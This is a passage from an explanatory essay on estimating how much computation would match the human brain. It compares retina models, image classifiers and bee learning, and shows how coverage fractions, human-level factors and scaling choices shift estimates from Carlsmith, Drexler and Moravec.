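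The stand-alone question also has two versions, because a front end that serves three tasks may do more than classification needs. For instance, V1 neurons detect the direction of movement and combine the images from the two eyes, but a classifier that receives one still picture needs neither. If classification required only 30 of the front end's 60 units, a region designed from scratch to classify would need 35 units instead of 65. The smaller figure is the better comparison for an efficient classifier, whose designers have removed whatever it doesn't need.

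Carlsmith also considers a redesign, but one in which evolution rebuilds the region to do everything except the task. He finds it hard to say how many neurons or how much energy this would save. Even a good estimate would give the wrong fraction for a stand-alone classifier, because depth and motion would still need most of the front end and the saving would be small. Drexler's definition fits better because it is based on what a neural system would need to do the machine's task.

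### The assumed range

Carlsmith assumes that tasks like image classification use between 1% of V1 and 10% of the whole visual cortex, with 1% of the visual cortex as a rough middle. He takes V1 to hold about 30% of the visual cortex's neurons, so the low end is 0.3% of the visual cortex and the high end is about 33 times higher. He calls these numbers "very made-up", but gives some reasons for them.

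He argues that the fraction, if it makes sense at all, can't be tiny, because researchers keep finding parallels between classifiers and the visual cortex. If classification were a billionth of the visual cortex's work, researchers would probably have missed the resemblance using tools as coarse as brain scans and recordings from a few hundred neurons.

The focus on V1 came from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Classifiers plausibly also do some of what later areas do, so crediting them with only part of V1's work is cautious. The assumed 1% is also well below the 7% from the recordings.

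This is a reasonable argument against a fraction as small as a billionth, but it's much weaker support for any particular percentage. The resemblance could reflect a part of the region's computation that is easy to see but takes little computing, such as detecting edges.

Carlsmith gives no separate argument for the upper limit of 10%, which could be too low because of the shared front end. If most of the visual cortex's work goes into features that every visual task uses, a region that only classified images might still need to do half as much work as the whole visual cortex, which is Drexler's upper bound. But the real visual cortex has many more than three jobs, and several of them, such as learning and processing motion, need work that a fixed classifier of still pictures never does. The example's 65% is invented, so it isn't evidence for either possibility.

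Drexler's central assumption for image classification is also 1% of the visual cortex. This isn't independent support for Carlsmith's middle value, because Carlsmith built on arguments from Amodei, and Drexler's work had inspired some of those.

### Bees and few-shot classifiers

The same problem arises with much smaller brains. Eleni Shor (2021), in *how does bee learning compare with machine learning*, compared bees with a network at few-shot image classification to check a claim in Cotra's forecast that vision networks can do about as much as bees with about as much computation. In few-shot classification, a learner sees only a few labelled examples of each category before sorting new pictures.

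Shor took the bees' performance from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Each bee flew into a maze, passed a sample picture and then chose among four others, one of which led to sugar water. The researchers trained the bees to find an exact match for the sample, using one picture each of a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. They then tested whether the bees would choose a different picture from the same category. The bees did so about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Shor estimates that the pictures were so far away that the bees saw them at a resolution of only about 20 by 20 pixels.

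The network, from a 2019 paper by Lee and colleagues, sorted 32-by-32-pixel pictures into five categories after seeing one example of each. It got 72.8% right. Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five options. The network needed about 2 × 10⁷ operations per picture.

To estimate the bees' computation, Shor applied Carlsmith's mechanistic method to a brain with a million neurons and a billion synapses:

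1. Modelling the synapses and the neurons' firing takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
2. The mushroom bodies, which handle much of a bee's visual processing and learning, contain about a third of its neurons, so they account for about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.
3. If a bee takes five seconds to choose a picture, the mushroom bodies perform about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per choice.

That is a thousand times as many as the network needed. But we can't tell from the comparison whether bees compute inefficiently or the task uses only a small part of the mushroom bodies. If the task used a thousandth of their capacity, the bees would be as efficient as the network. Shor assumed the task used most of their capacity, and acknowledged that ignoring everything else a bee's brain can do was probably the comparison's largest bias against bees.

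The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection in the comments. Bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth, and they can probably recognise a much wider variety of images than the network can. They may also sometimes know the right answer but fly elsewhere because they want to do something else. Shah guessed at a correction factor of about 50 for all this, which would leave the network 20 times as efficient as the bees. If the whole correction were for coverage, the task would take up 2% of the mushroom bodies. Applying Carlsmith's range of 0.3–10% to the mushroom bodies would leave the network 3 to 100 times as efficient as the bees.

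The assumed five seconds affects the result just as much. Shor chose this number somewhat arbitrarily, after calculating from the experiment's schedule that each visit to the maze lasted less than 30 seconds. If a bee needed only a tenth of a second to recognise a picture, as people do, the gap would be a factor of 20 before any correction for coverage. With Shah's correction as well, the bees would come out more efficient than the network.

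Bees may need longer than a glance, though, because they scan patterns as they fly. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a digital model of a bee's brain in which these movements produce clear, efficient signals, so very few brain cells can handle complex visual tasks. According to Yale Scientific, the model receives five patches of a scene one after another instead of the whole image at once. If real bees work this way, the task needs far less than a third of the brain. Their task also differs from the network's, because a bee has to gather the picture piece by piece, while the network receives it in a single input.

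## How the choice of definition changes the compute estimate

Compute estimates for the same brain region can differ by a factor of thousands, depending on what the machine is required to do. The clearest example is the retina, where the estimates start with the same million ganglion cells and differ mainly in what the machine must compute for each one.

### The cost of imitating a retina

In Moravec's count, each ganglion cell reports edges or motion, and each report costs about 100 instructions:

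10⁶ cells × 100 instructions × 10 reports per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

These are computer instructions rather than floating-point operations, but the two are close enough for an estimate this rough.

The convolutional network from Stephen Baccus's laboratory has a stricter task. Every 10 milliseconds, it has to predict how fast a particular ganglion cell is firing. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with Baccus, the laboratory counted the operations in one run as follows:

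| Layer | Units | Operations per unit | Operations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,368 | 18,001 | 187 million |
| Second | 5,408 | 1,937 | 10.5 million |
| Output | 1 per ganglion cell | 10,816 | 0.01 million per cell |

Each first-layer unit multiplies 9,000 input values (15 × 15 pixels in each of 40 frames) by its weights, sums the products and replaces a negative total with zero. With one ganglion cell, the network performs about 197 million operations per run, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at 100 runs a second.

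Nearly all of this goes into the first layer, which many ganglion cells can share. Each extra cell adds only its own 10,816 operations per run, so the cost per cell falls steeply:

| Ganglion cells sharing the network | Total FLOP/s | FLOP/s per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 1.97 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 676 | 2.04 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 2,500 | 2.24 × 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁶ |

A typical experiment records 5–15 cells, but Baccus could easily imagine one network covering 676, the number of positions in its second layer, or 2,500, the number of pixels in its input. Carlsmith divides the network's compute by 2,500 and rounds the result to 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for a million cells. He says he is unsure of the right number of cells to divide by. If every ganglion cell needed its own copy of the network, the estimate for the retina would be 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s,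 about 2,000 times as much, for exactly the same predictions.

Carlsmith's choice amounts to covering the retina with 400 copies of the network, with one pixel for each ganglion cell. The human retina has about five million cones, or about five per ganglion cell. Using one pixel per cone instead would require 2,000 copies and raise the compute estimate to about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

The recurrent network that Batty and colleagues fitted to macaque parasol cells works in steps of 0.83 milliseconds. Carlsmith counted its operations himself, and the network's designers have not confirmed the count. At each step, 50 units receive a patch of 31 × 31 pixels along with the 50 units' own previous activity. A second layer of 50 units receives the first layer's activity and its own previous activity:

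- First layer: (961 + 50) × 50 = 50,550 multiplications
- Second layer: (50 + 50) × 50 = 5,000 multiplications

Including the additions, one step takes about 111,000 operations. At 1,200 steps a second, that is about 1.3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds this to 10⁸ and assumes one network per ganglion cell, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina.

The tenfold difference between Carlsmith's figures for the two networks comes mostly from their different time steps. When 2,500 cells share the convolutional network, it takes about 90,000 operations per cell per run, close to the recurrent network's 111,000, but the recurrent network runs 12 times as often.

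An endnote in the Open Philanthropy edition of Carlsmith's report adds an estimate that falls between Moravec's and these. Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed at least one multiplication for each of the retina's roughly one billion synapses, 12 times a second, which comes to about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If all four estimates use Moravec's scale-up factor of 100,000, only the machine's task and design separate them:

| What the machine computes | Retina, FLOP/s | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
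|---|---|---|
| Edges and motion, 10 times a second | 10⁹ | 10¹⁴ |
| One multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| Each cell's firing in 10-millisecond steps | 10¹³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Each cell's firing in 0.83-millisecond steps | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁹ |

### Why the fitted networks cost so much more

Moravec's count comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each ganglion cell, while the shared convolutional network needs about 9,000 times as many operations. The network's dimensions account for the whole of this gap:

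| Difference from Moravec's count | Factor |
|---|---|
| 100 runs a second instead of 10 | 10 |
| Filters that cover 40 frames instead of one | 40 |
| 450 operations per frame for each filter instead of 100 | 4.5 |
| About four first-layer units per ganglion cell instead of one | 4.1 |
| The second and output layers | 1.2 |

Stricter matching requires faster runs, because output produced only ten times a second would miss the timing of a burst. Some of the 40 frames and some of the extra units are needed for functions that Moravec left out, such as anticipating a moving object. But those functions probably don't need anywhere near 9,000 weights per filter.

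A filter with 9,000 independent weights can represent any pattern and any change in it over 0.4 seconds. If a cell instead responds to one fixed pattern, and its response rises and falls over time, a program could do less work. It could apply the pattern's 225 weights once to each new frame, store the result, and take a weighted sum of the last 40 results. This needs 265 multiplications instead of 9,000. Giving the surround its own pattern and delay would bring the total to 530, about a seventeenth of 9,000. A network built this way might predict less accurately, so the saving is only a possibility.

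The recurrent network is better evidence that the convolutional one is oversized. Because it is recurrent, it doesn't have to reprocess 40 frames at every step. Without any sharing between cells, it takes 111,000 operations per step, while the convolutional network takes 197 million. The comparison isn't exact, because the two networks predict different types of cell in different species, but those differences can't easily explain a gap of almost 1,800 times.

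In his report for Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith also suspects that both networks use more computation than the retina's job requires. Their sizes reflect their designers' choices, and researchers haven't established how large a network has to be for a given accuracy. Assuming Moravec was right about edges and motion, Carlsmith would be somewhat surprised if the functions Moravec omitted multiplied the required computation by 10,000 or 100,000. The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that he expected Moravec's robot vision figures to be accurate.

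Carlsmith also compares the retinal network with an image classifier, EfficientNet-B2. The classifier takes about 10⁹ operations per picture if a multiplication and its addition count as one operation, or 2 × 10⁹ if they count separately, as they do in Baccus's figures. At ten pictures a second, it therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, much the same as the retinal network, but it takes in about 60 times as many values per picture and also identifies the object. It can do more with similar FLOP/s partly because it processes fewer frames per second, so it performs about nine times as many operations per run as the retinal network.

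The number of units in the retinal network does not look excessive. Baccus suggested that a model of the whole retina might need something like one unit per cell. Besides its photoreceptors and ganglion cells, the retina has about ten million cells, or ten for every ganglion cell, while the shared network has about six internal units for every ganglion cell. Baccus has sometimes thought that another layer might be necessary, but one like the second layer would add only about 5% to the compute. So if the network is too big, the most likely reason is the size of its first-layer filters.

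It is also unclear how accurate the predictions need to be. Baccus pointed out that a model could miss a tiger hiding in the bushes and lose only a tiny part of its correlation with the retina's response. A network that never missed the tiger might have to be larger than current ones, or it might only need different training.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's factor of 100,000 comes from comparing the brain's volume with the retina's. Other measures give quite different factors, according to the ranges that Carlsmith collected:

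| Basis for scaling up | Factor |
|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 1,000–10,000 |
| Energy use | 4,000 |
| Mass or volume | 4,000–100,000 |
| Number of synapses | 100,000–1,000,000 |

Part of the range for mass comes from disagreement about the retina's weight, which Moravec took to be 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar took to be 0.4 grams.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he first scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, which gave 10¹³ operations per second for the brain instead of 10¹⁴. He later argued against using neuron count because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who has studied brain emulation, prefers neuron count because the retina's tissue differs from the brain's in structure. Drexler, in his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, accepts scaling by volume but presumes that an active retina does more per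 unit of volume than the rest of the brain. Correcting for this would put Moravec's estimate below 10¹³.

Across all combinations of task and scaling factor, the retinal estimates range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The choice of machine accounts for five of those eight orders of magnitude, and the scaling factor accounts for the other three.

### Carlsmith's three estimates from the visual cortex

Carlsmith starts from EfficientNet-B2 at ten pictures a second, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In the middle estimate, the human-level factor is 100 and the coverage fraction is 1%. If the visual cortex is 10% of the brain, the top of his 1–10% range, the result is:

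(10¹⁰ × 100) ÷ (0.01 × 0.1) = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

If the visual cortex is only 1% of the brain, the result is 10¹⁶. The same steps give the other two estimates:

| Estimate | Coverage fraction | Human-level factor | Human-level classification, FLOP/s | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 | 10¹¹ | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% | 100 | 10¹² | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% | 1,000 | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

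The highest estimate is about 33,000 times the lowest. This is the product of a 100-fold range in the human-level factor, a 33-fold range in the coverage fraction, and a 10-fold range in the number of neurons in the visual cortex. Carlsmith combines his most generous assumptions in the low estimate and his most demanding ones in the high estimate. Mixing them gives a result closer to the middle. For example, a coverage fraction of 10% with a human-level factor of 1,000 again gives 10¹⁵–10¹⁶.

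Even the number of neurons is poorly known. A 1995 estimate put about 280 million in human V1. Two more recent studies found 675 million in a chimpanzee's V1 and 737 million in the V1 of just one chimpanzee hemisphere. The human cortex has about twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, which suggests 1–3 billion for human V1. Carlsmith found no good count for the whole visual cortex, so his 1–10% is a rough estimate.

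### Changing one assumption at a time

The middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which assumes the visual cortex is 10% of the brain, is a convenient starting point for testing each assumption separately.

Raising the coverage fraction from 1% to 10% lowers the estimate to 10¹⁴, and lowering it to 0.3% raises the estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁵. Drexler's wider bounds of 0.5% and 50% give 2 × 10¹⁵ and 2 × 10¹³. Carlsmith derived a fraction of 7% of V1 from recordings. Since V1 has about 30% of the visual cortex's neurons, this is only about 2% of the visual cortex, and using it lowers the estimate by about half.

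**Human-level factor.** A factor of 1 gives a compute estimate of 10¹³, a factor of 10 gives 10¹⁴, and a factor of 1,000 gives 10¹⁶. A factor of 1 is enough for clear photographs seen only briefly.

The estimate also depends on the frame rate, meaning how many times a second the network runs. One run per eye movement would halve the estimate. Carlsmith also cites an experiment in which people did better than chance at grasping what was in pictures shown at 13-millisecond intervals. Matching that pace would take 77 runs a second and raise the estimate nearly eightfold, but he considers better than chance too low a standard. Matching the recurrent retinal network's 1,200 steps a second would raise the estimate above 10¹⁷. Using that rate would be a mistake unless the coverage fraction rose too, because the extra runs wouldn't reproduce any more of what the cortex does.

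EfficientDet-D7, which locates the objects in a picture as well as naming them, takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per picture, roughly 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. Replacing EfficientNet-B2 with it raises the estimate to 3 × 10¹⁷ if nothing else changes. But a machine that locates objects does more of what the visual cortex does, so the coverage fraction should rise too.

The fraction can't rise enough to cancel the whole increase, because it would have to go from 1% to 300%. Even if the visual cortex did nothing but locate objects, the estimate would still be 3 × 10¹⁵, three times the starting point. So at least one of the original numbers must be wrong for this task. The human-level factor is an obvious candidate, since Carlsmith chose 100 based on how classifiers cope with unfamiliar photographs, and a network that locates objects may need a different factor. The coverage fraction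 for naming objects could also be less than 1%, or EfficientDet-D7 could use much more compute than locating objects requires.

Using ResNet-101, an older classifier, instead of EfficientNet-B2 would raise the estimate to 10¹⁶ for the same task, because ResNet-101 takes about ten times as many operations per picture.

The compute estimate also depends on which operations are counted. Many multiplications in a network are by zero, so their result is known in advance. Carlsmith cites a chipmaker's estimate that 50–98% of multiplications on ordinary hardware are wasted in this way. Leaving them out would cut the estimate by a factor of 2 to 50. Carlsmith counts only useful operations in his estimates from neurons and synapses, so doing the same here would make the comparison between the two methods fairer.

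The visual cortex's share of the brain depends on whether it is measured by volume or by number of neurons, because about 50 billion of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum, which makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass. Using Drexler's figure of about 20% by volume would halve the compute estimate.

### Repeating the middle estimate with a newer network

SigLIP 2, the family of Google networks whose ObjectNet scores appeared earlier, makes it possible to replace part of the human-level factor with a real machine. The version with 0.3 billion weights takes roughly 1.7 × 10¹¹ operations per picture, or 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. If it is already as good as a person at the task, the human-level factor is 1:

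(1.7 × 10¹² × 1) ÷ (0.01 × 0.1) = 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

The version with 1.1 billion weights gives 6 × 10¹⁵. Both results are close to Carlsmith's middle estimate, but they aren't evidence for or against a coverage fraction of 1%, because they use the same 1%.

Switching to the newer network but keeping the factor of 100 would give an estimate of 1.7 × 10¹⁷. This would double-count the computation needed for better recognition, which the factor was meant to cover and the newer network's operation count already includes.

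### Matching the cost to the coverage

A compute estimate can be based on naming objects, even though that is only a small part of vision, as long as the compute and the coverage fraction are for the same task.

Suppose that naming objects at a human level takes 10¹² FLOP/s and is exactly 1% of the visual cortex's work, so that all of its work takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. An estimator can combine the costs and the fractions in four ways:

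| Cost of the machine | Divided by the fraction for naming (1%) | Divided by the fraction for everything (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects, 10¹² | 10¹⁴, correct | 10¹², 100 times too low |
| Everything, 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶, 100 times too high | 10¹⁴, correct |

A narrow machine gives the right compute estimate if the estimator accounts for how little of the brain region's task it performs. In practice, a broader machine is safer because its coverage fraction, the share of the task it performs, is closer to 100%, which leaves less room for error in guessing that fraction.

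Drexler built this matching into his method by defining his fraction in terms of the machine's own task. For image classification, he takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and assumes 1% of a visual cortex that makes up 10% of the brain, or a thousandth of the brain altogether. This implies 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He does the same for other tasks:

| Task | Machine, FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain | Implied whole brain, FLOP/s |
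|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 10¹⁰ | 0.1% | 10¹³ |
| Transcribing speech | 10⁹ | 0.1% | 10¹² |
| Translating a sentence a second | 10¹¹ | 1% | 10¹³ |

The machines' compute requirements differ by a factor of 100, while the resulting estimates differ by only a factor of 10. This is mildly reassuring, but Drexler chose the share of the brain assigned to each task himself, and a different guess for any share would change the corresponding estimate proportionally.

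Drexler's figure for image classification is 100 times lower than Carlsmith's middle estimate, although both start with 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for the machine and assume that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, which is 10% of the brain. The estimates differ only because Carlsmith multiplies by 100 to account for the extra compute the machine would need to reach human-level performance. Both calculations are internally consistent because the 1% means something different in each. Drexler uses it for the share of the visual cortex needed to classify images as well as the machine does, which requires no such adjustment, while Carlsmith uses it for the share needed to classify them as well as a person does.

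But if human-level classification takes 100 times as much work as the machine's version, for neurons as well as for chips, then Drexler's fraction should be 100 times smaller than Carlsmith's, not equal to it. Either Drexler's estimate is too low or Carlsmith's is too high, unless neurons need far fewer resources than machines to do the extra work.

### An estimate that gives a classifier credit for all of V1

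*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a LessWrong post by Zarncke, is a real case of a mismatch. It uses CoAtNet-7, a large classifier that takes 2.6 × 10¹² operations per picture, and compares it with V1, which it takes to have 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or about 0.33%. At ten pictures a second:

(2.6 × 10¹² × 10) ÷ 0.0033 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

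This estimate falls within Carlsmith's middle range, but largely by coincidence. Zarncke's machine, CoAtNet-7, uses 2,600 times as much compute as EfficientNet-B2, which raises the estimate, but crediting it with everything V1 does, instead of 1% of the visual cortex's work, lowers it. Changing either choice moves the estimate outside the range. Replacing CoAtNet-7 with EfficientNet-B2 gives 3 × 10¹², and crediting CoAtNet-7 with only 1% of V1's work gives 8 × 10¹⁷.

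Zarncke later accepted that the coverage fraction was too high, and correcting it would raise the estimate. Using a newer count of 3 billion neurons in V1 would lower the estimate from 8 × 10¹⁵ to about 7 × 10¹⁴.

The post also shows how much including learning in the task could change the estimate. Training CoAtNet-7 took about 2 × 10²³ operations. Spread over the first 18 years of a person's life, that is 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 14 times the compute needed to run the network ten times a second. Kording guesses that learning would only double the total.

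### Enough computing power and the minimum

All these figures estimate how much computing would be enough if their assumptions were true, and none is a minimum. Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes* extends Carlsmith's bridge comparison to a bridge made of steel. An engineer could calculate how many bricks would do the same job as the steel, and the functional method similarly estimates how much arithmetic would do the same job as the neurons.

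There are reasons to think a design more efficient than the brain's exists. Evolution had to build the brain from slow and unreliable parts, fit its plan into a small genome, and improve it by small changes without starting over. Engineers face none of these limits. However, a compute estimate described as "sufficient" isn't necessarily cautious, because it may be too low if it assumes too large a coverage fraction.

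Moravec's compute estimate in *Ripples and Puddles* assumes that programs imitate the brain in pieces about the size of an edge detector, where a few hundred thousand calculations a second do the job of a few hundred neurons. Imitating every neuron separately would take more compute, perhaps much more, because it rules out shortcuts that span many neurons. Imitating larger pieces would take less, but people would first have to find efficient programs, which gets harder as the pieces grow.

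Requiring a machine to copy the brain's mechanism in fine detail greatly raises the compute estimate. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom for emulating a brain at the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop thought most plausible. These are 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. According to Drexler, the first corresponds to a network of spiking neurons and the second to a simulation of the neurons' electrical behaviour. The lowest of the three estimates is 1,000 times Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the highest is ten billion times that figure.

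### The size of each effect

The table compares each retinal choice with the alternative named beside it. Unless otherwise noted, each of the other rows starts from the middle visual cortex estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and changes one thing.

| Choice | Direction | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Retina** | | |
| Predict each cell's firing instead of detecting edges and motion | Up | 10,000–100,000 times |
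| Share the convolutional network among 2,500 cells instead of using one copy per cell | Down | About 2,000 times |
| Scale up by synapses instead of neurons | Up | 10–1,000 times |
| **Visual cortex** | | |
| Give the classifier credit for all of the visual cortex | Down | 100 times |
| Use a coverage fraction of 10% | Down | 10 times |
| Use a coverage fraction of 7% of V1 | Down | 2 times |
| Use a coverage fraction of 0.3% | Up | 3 times |
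| Treat the classifier as already human-level | Down | 100 times |
| Use a human-level factor of 1,000 | Up | 10 times |
| Run once per eye movement | Down | 2 times |
| Run 1,200 times a second | Up | 120 times |
| Locate objects, with the same coverage fraction | Up | 300 times |
| Locate objects, with a coverage fraction of 100% | Up | 3 times |
| Leave out multiplications by zero | Down | 2–50 times |
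| Include learning | Up | 2–14 times |
| Emulate the brain's neurons instead of matching what they do | Up | 1,000 to 10 billion times |
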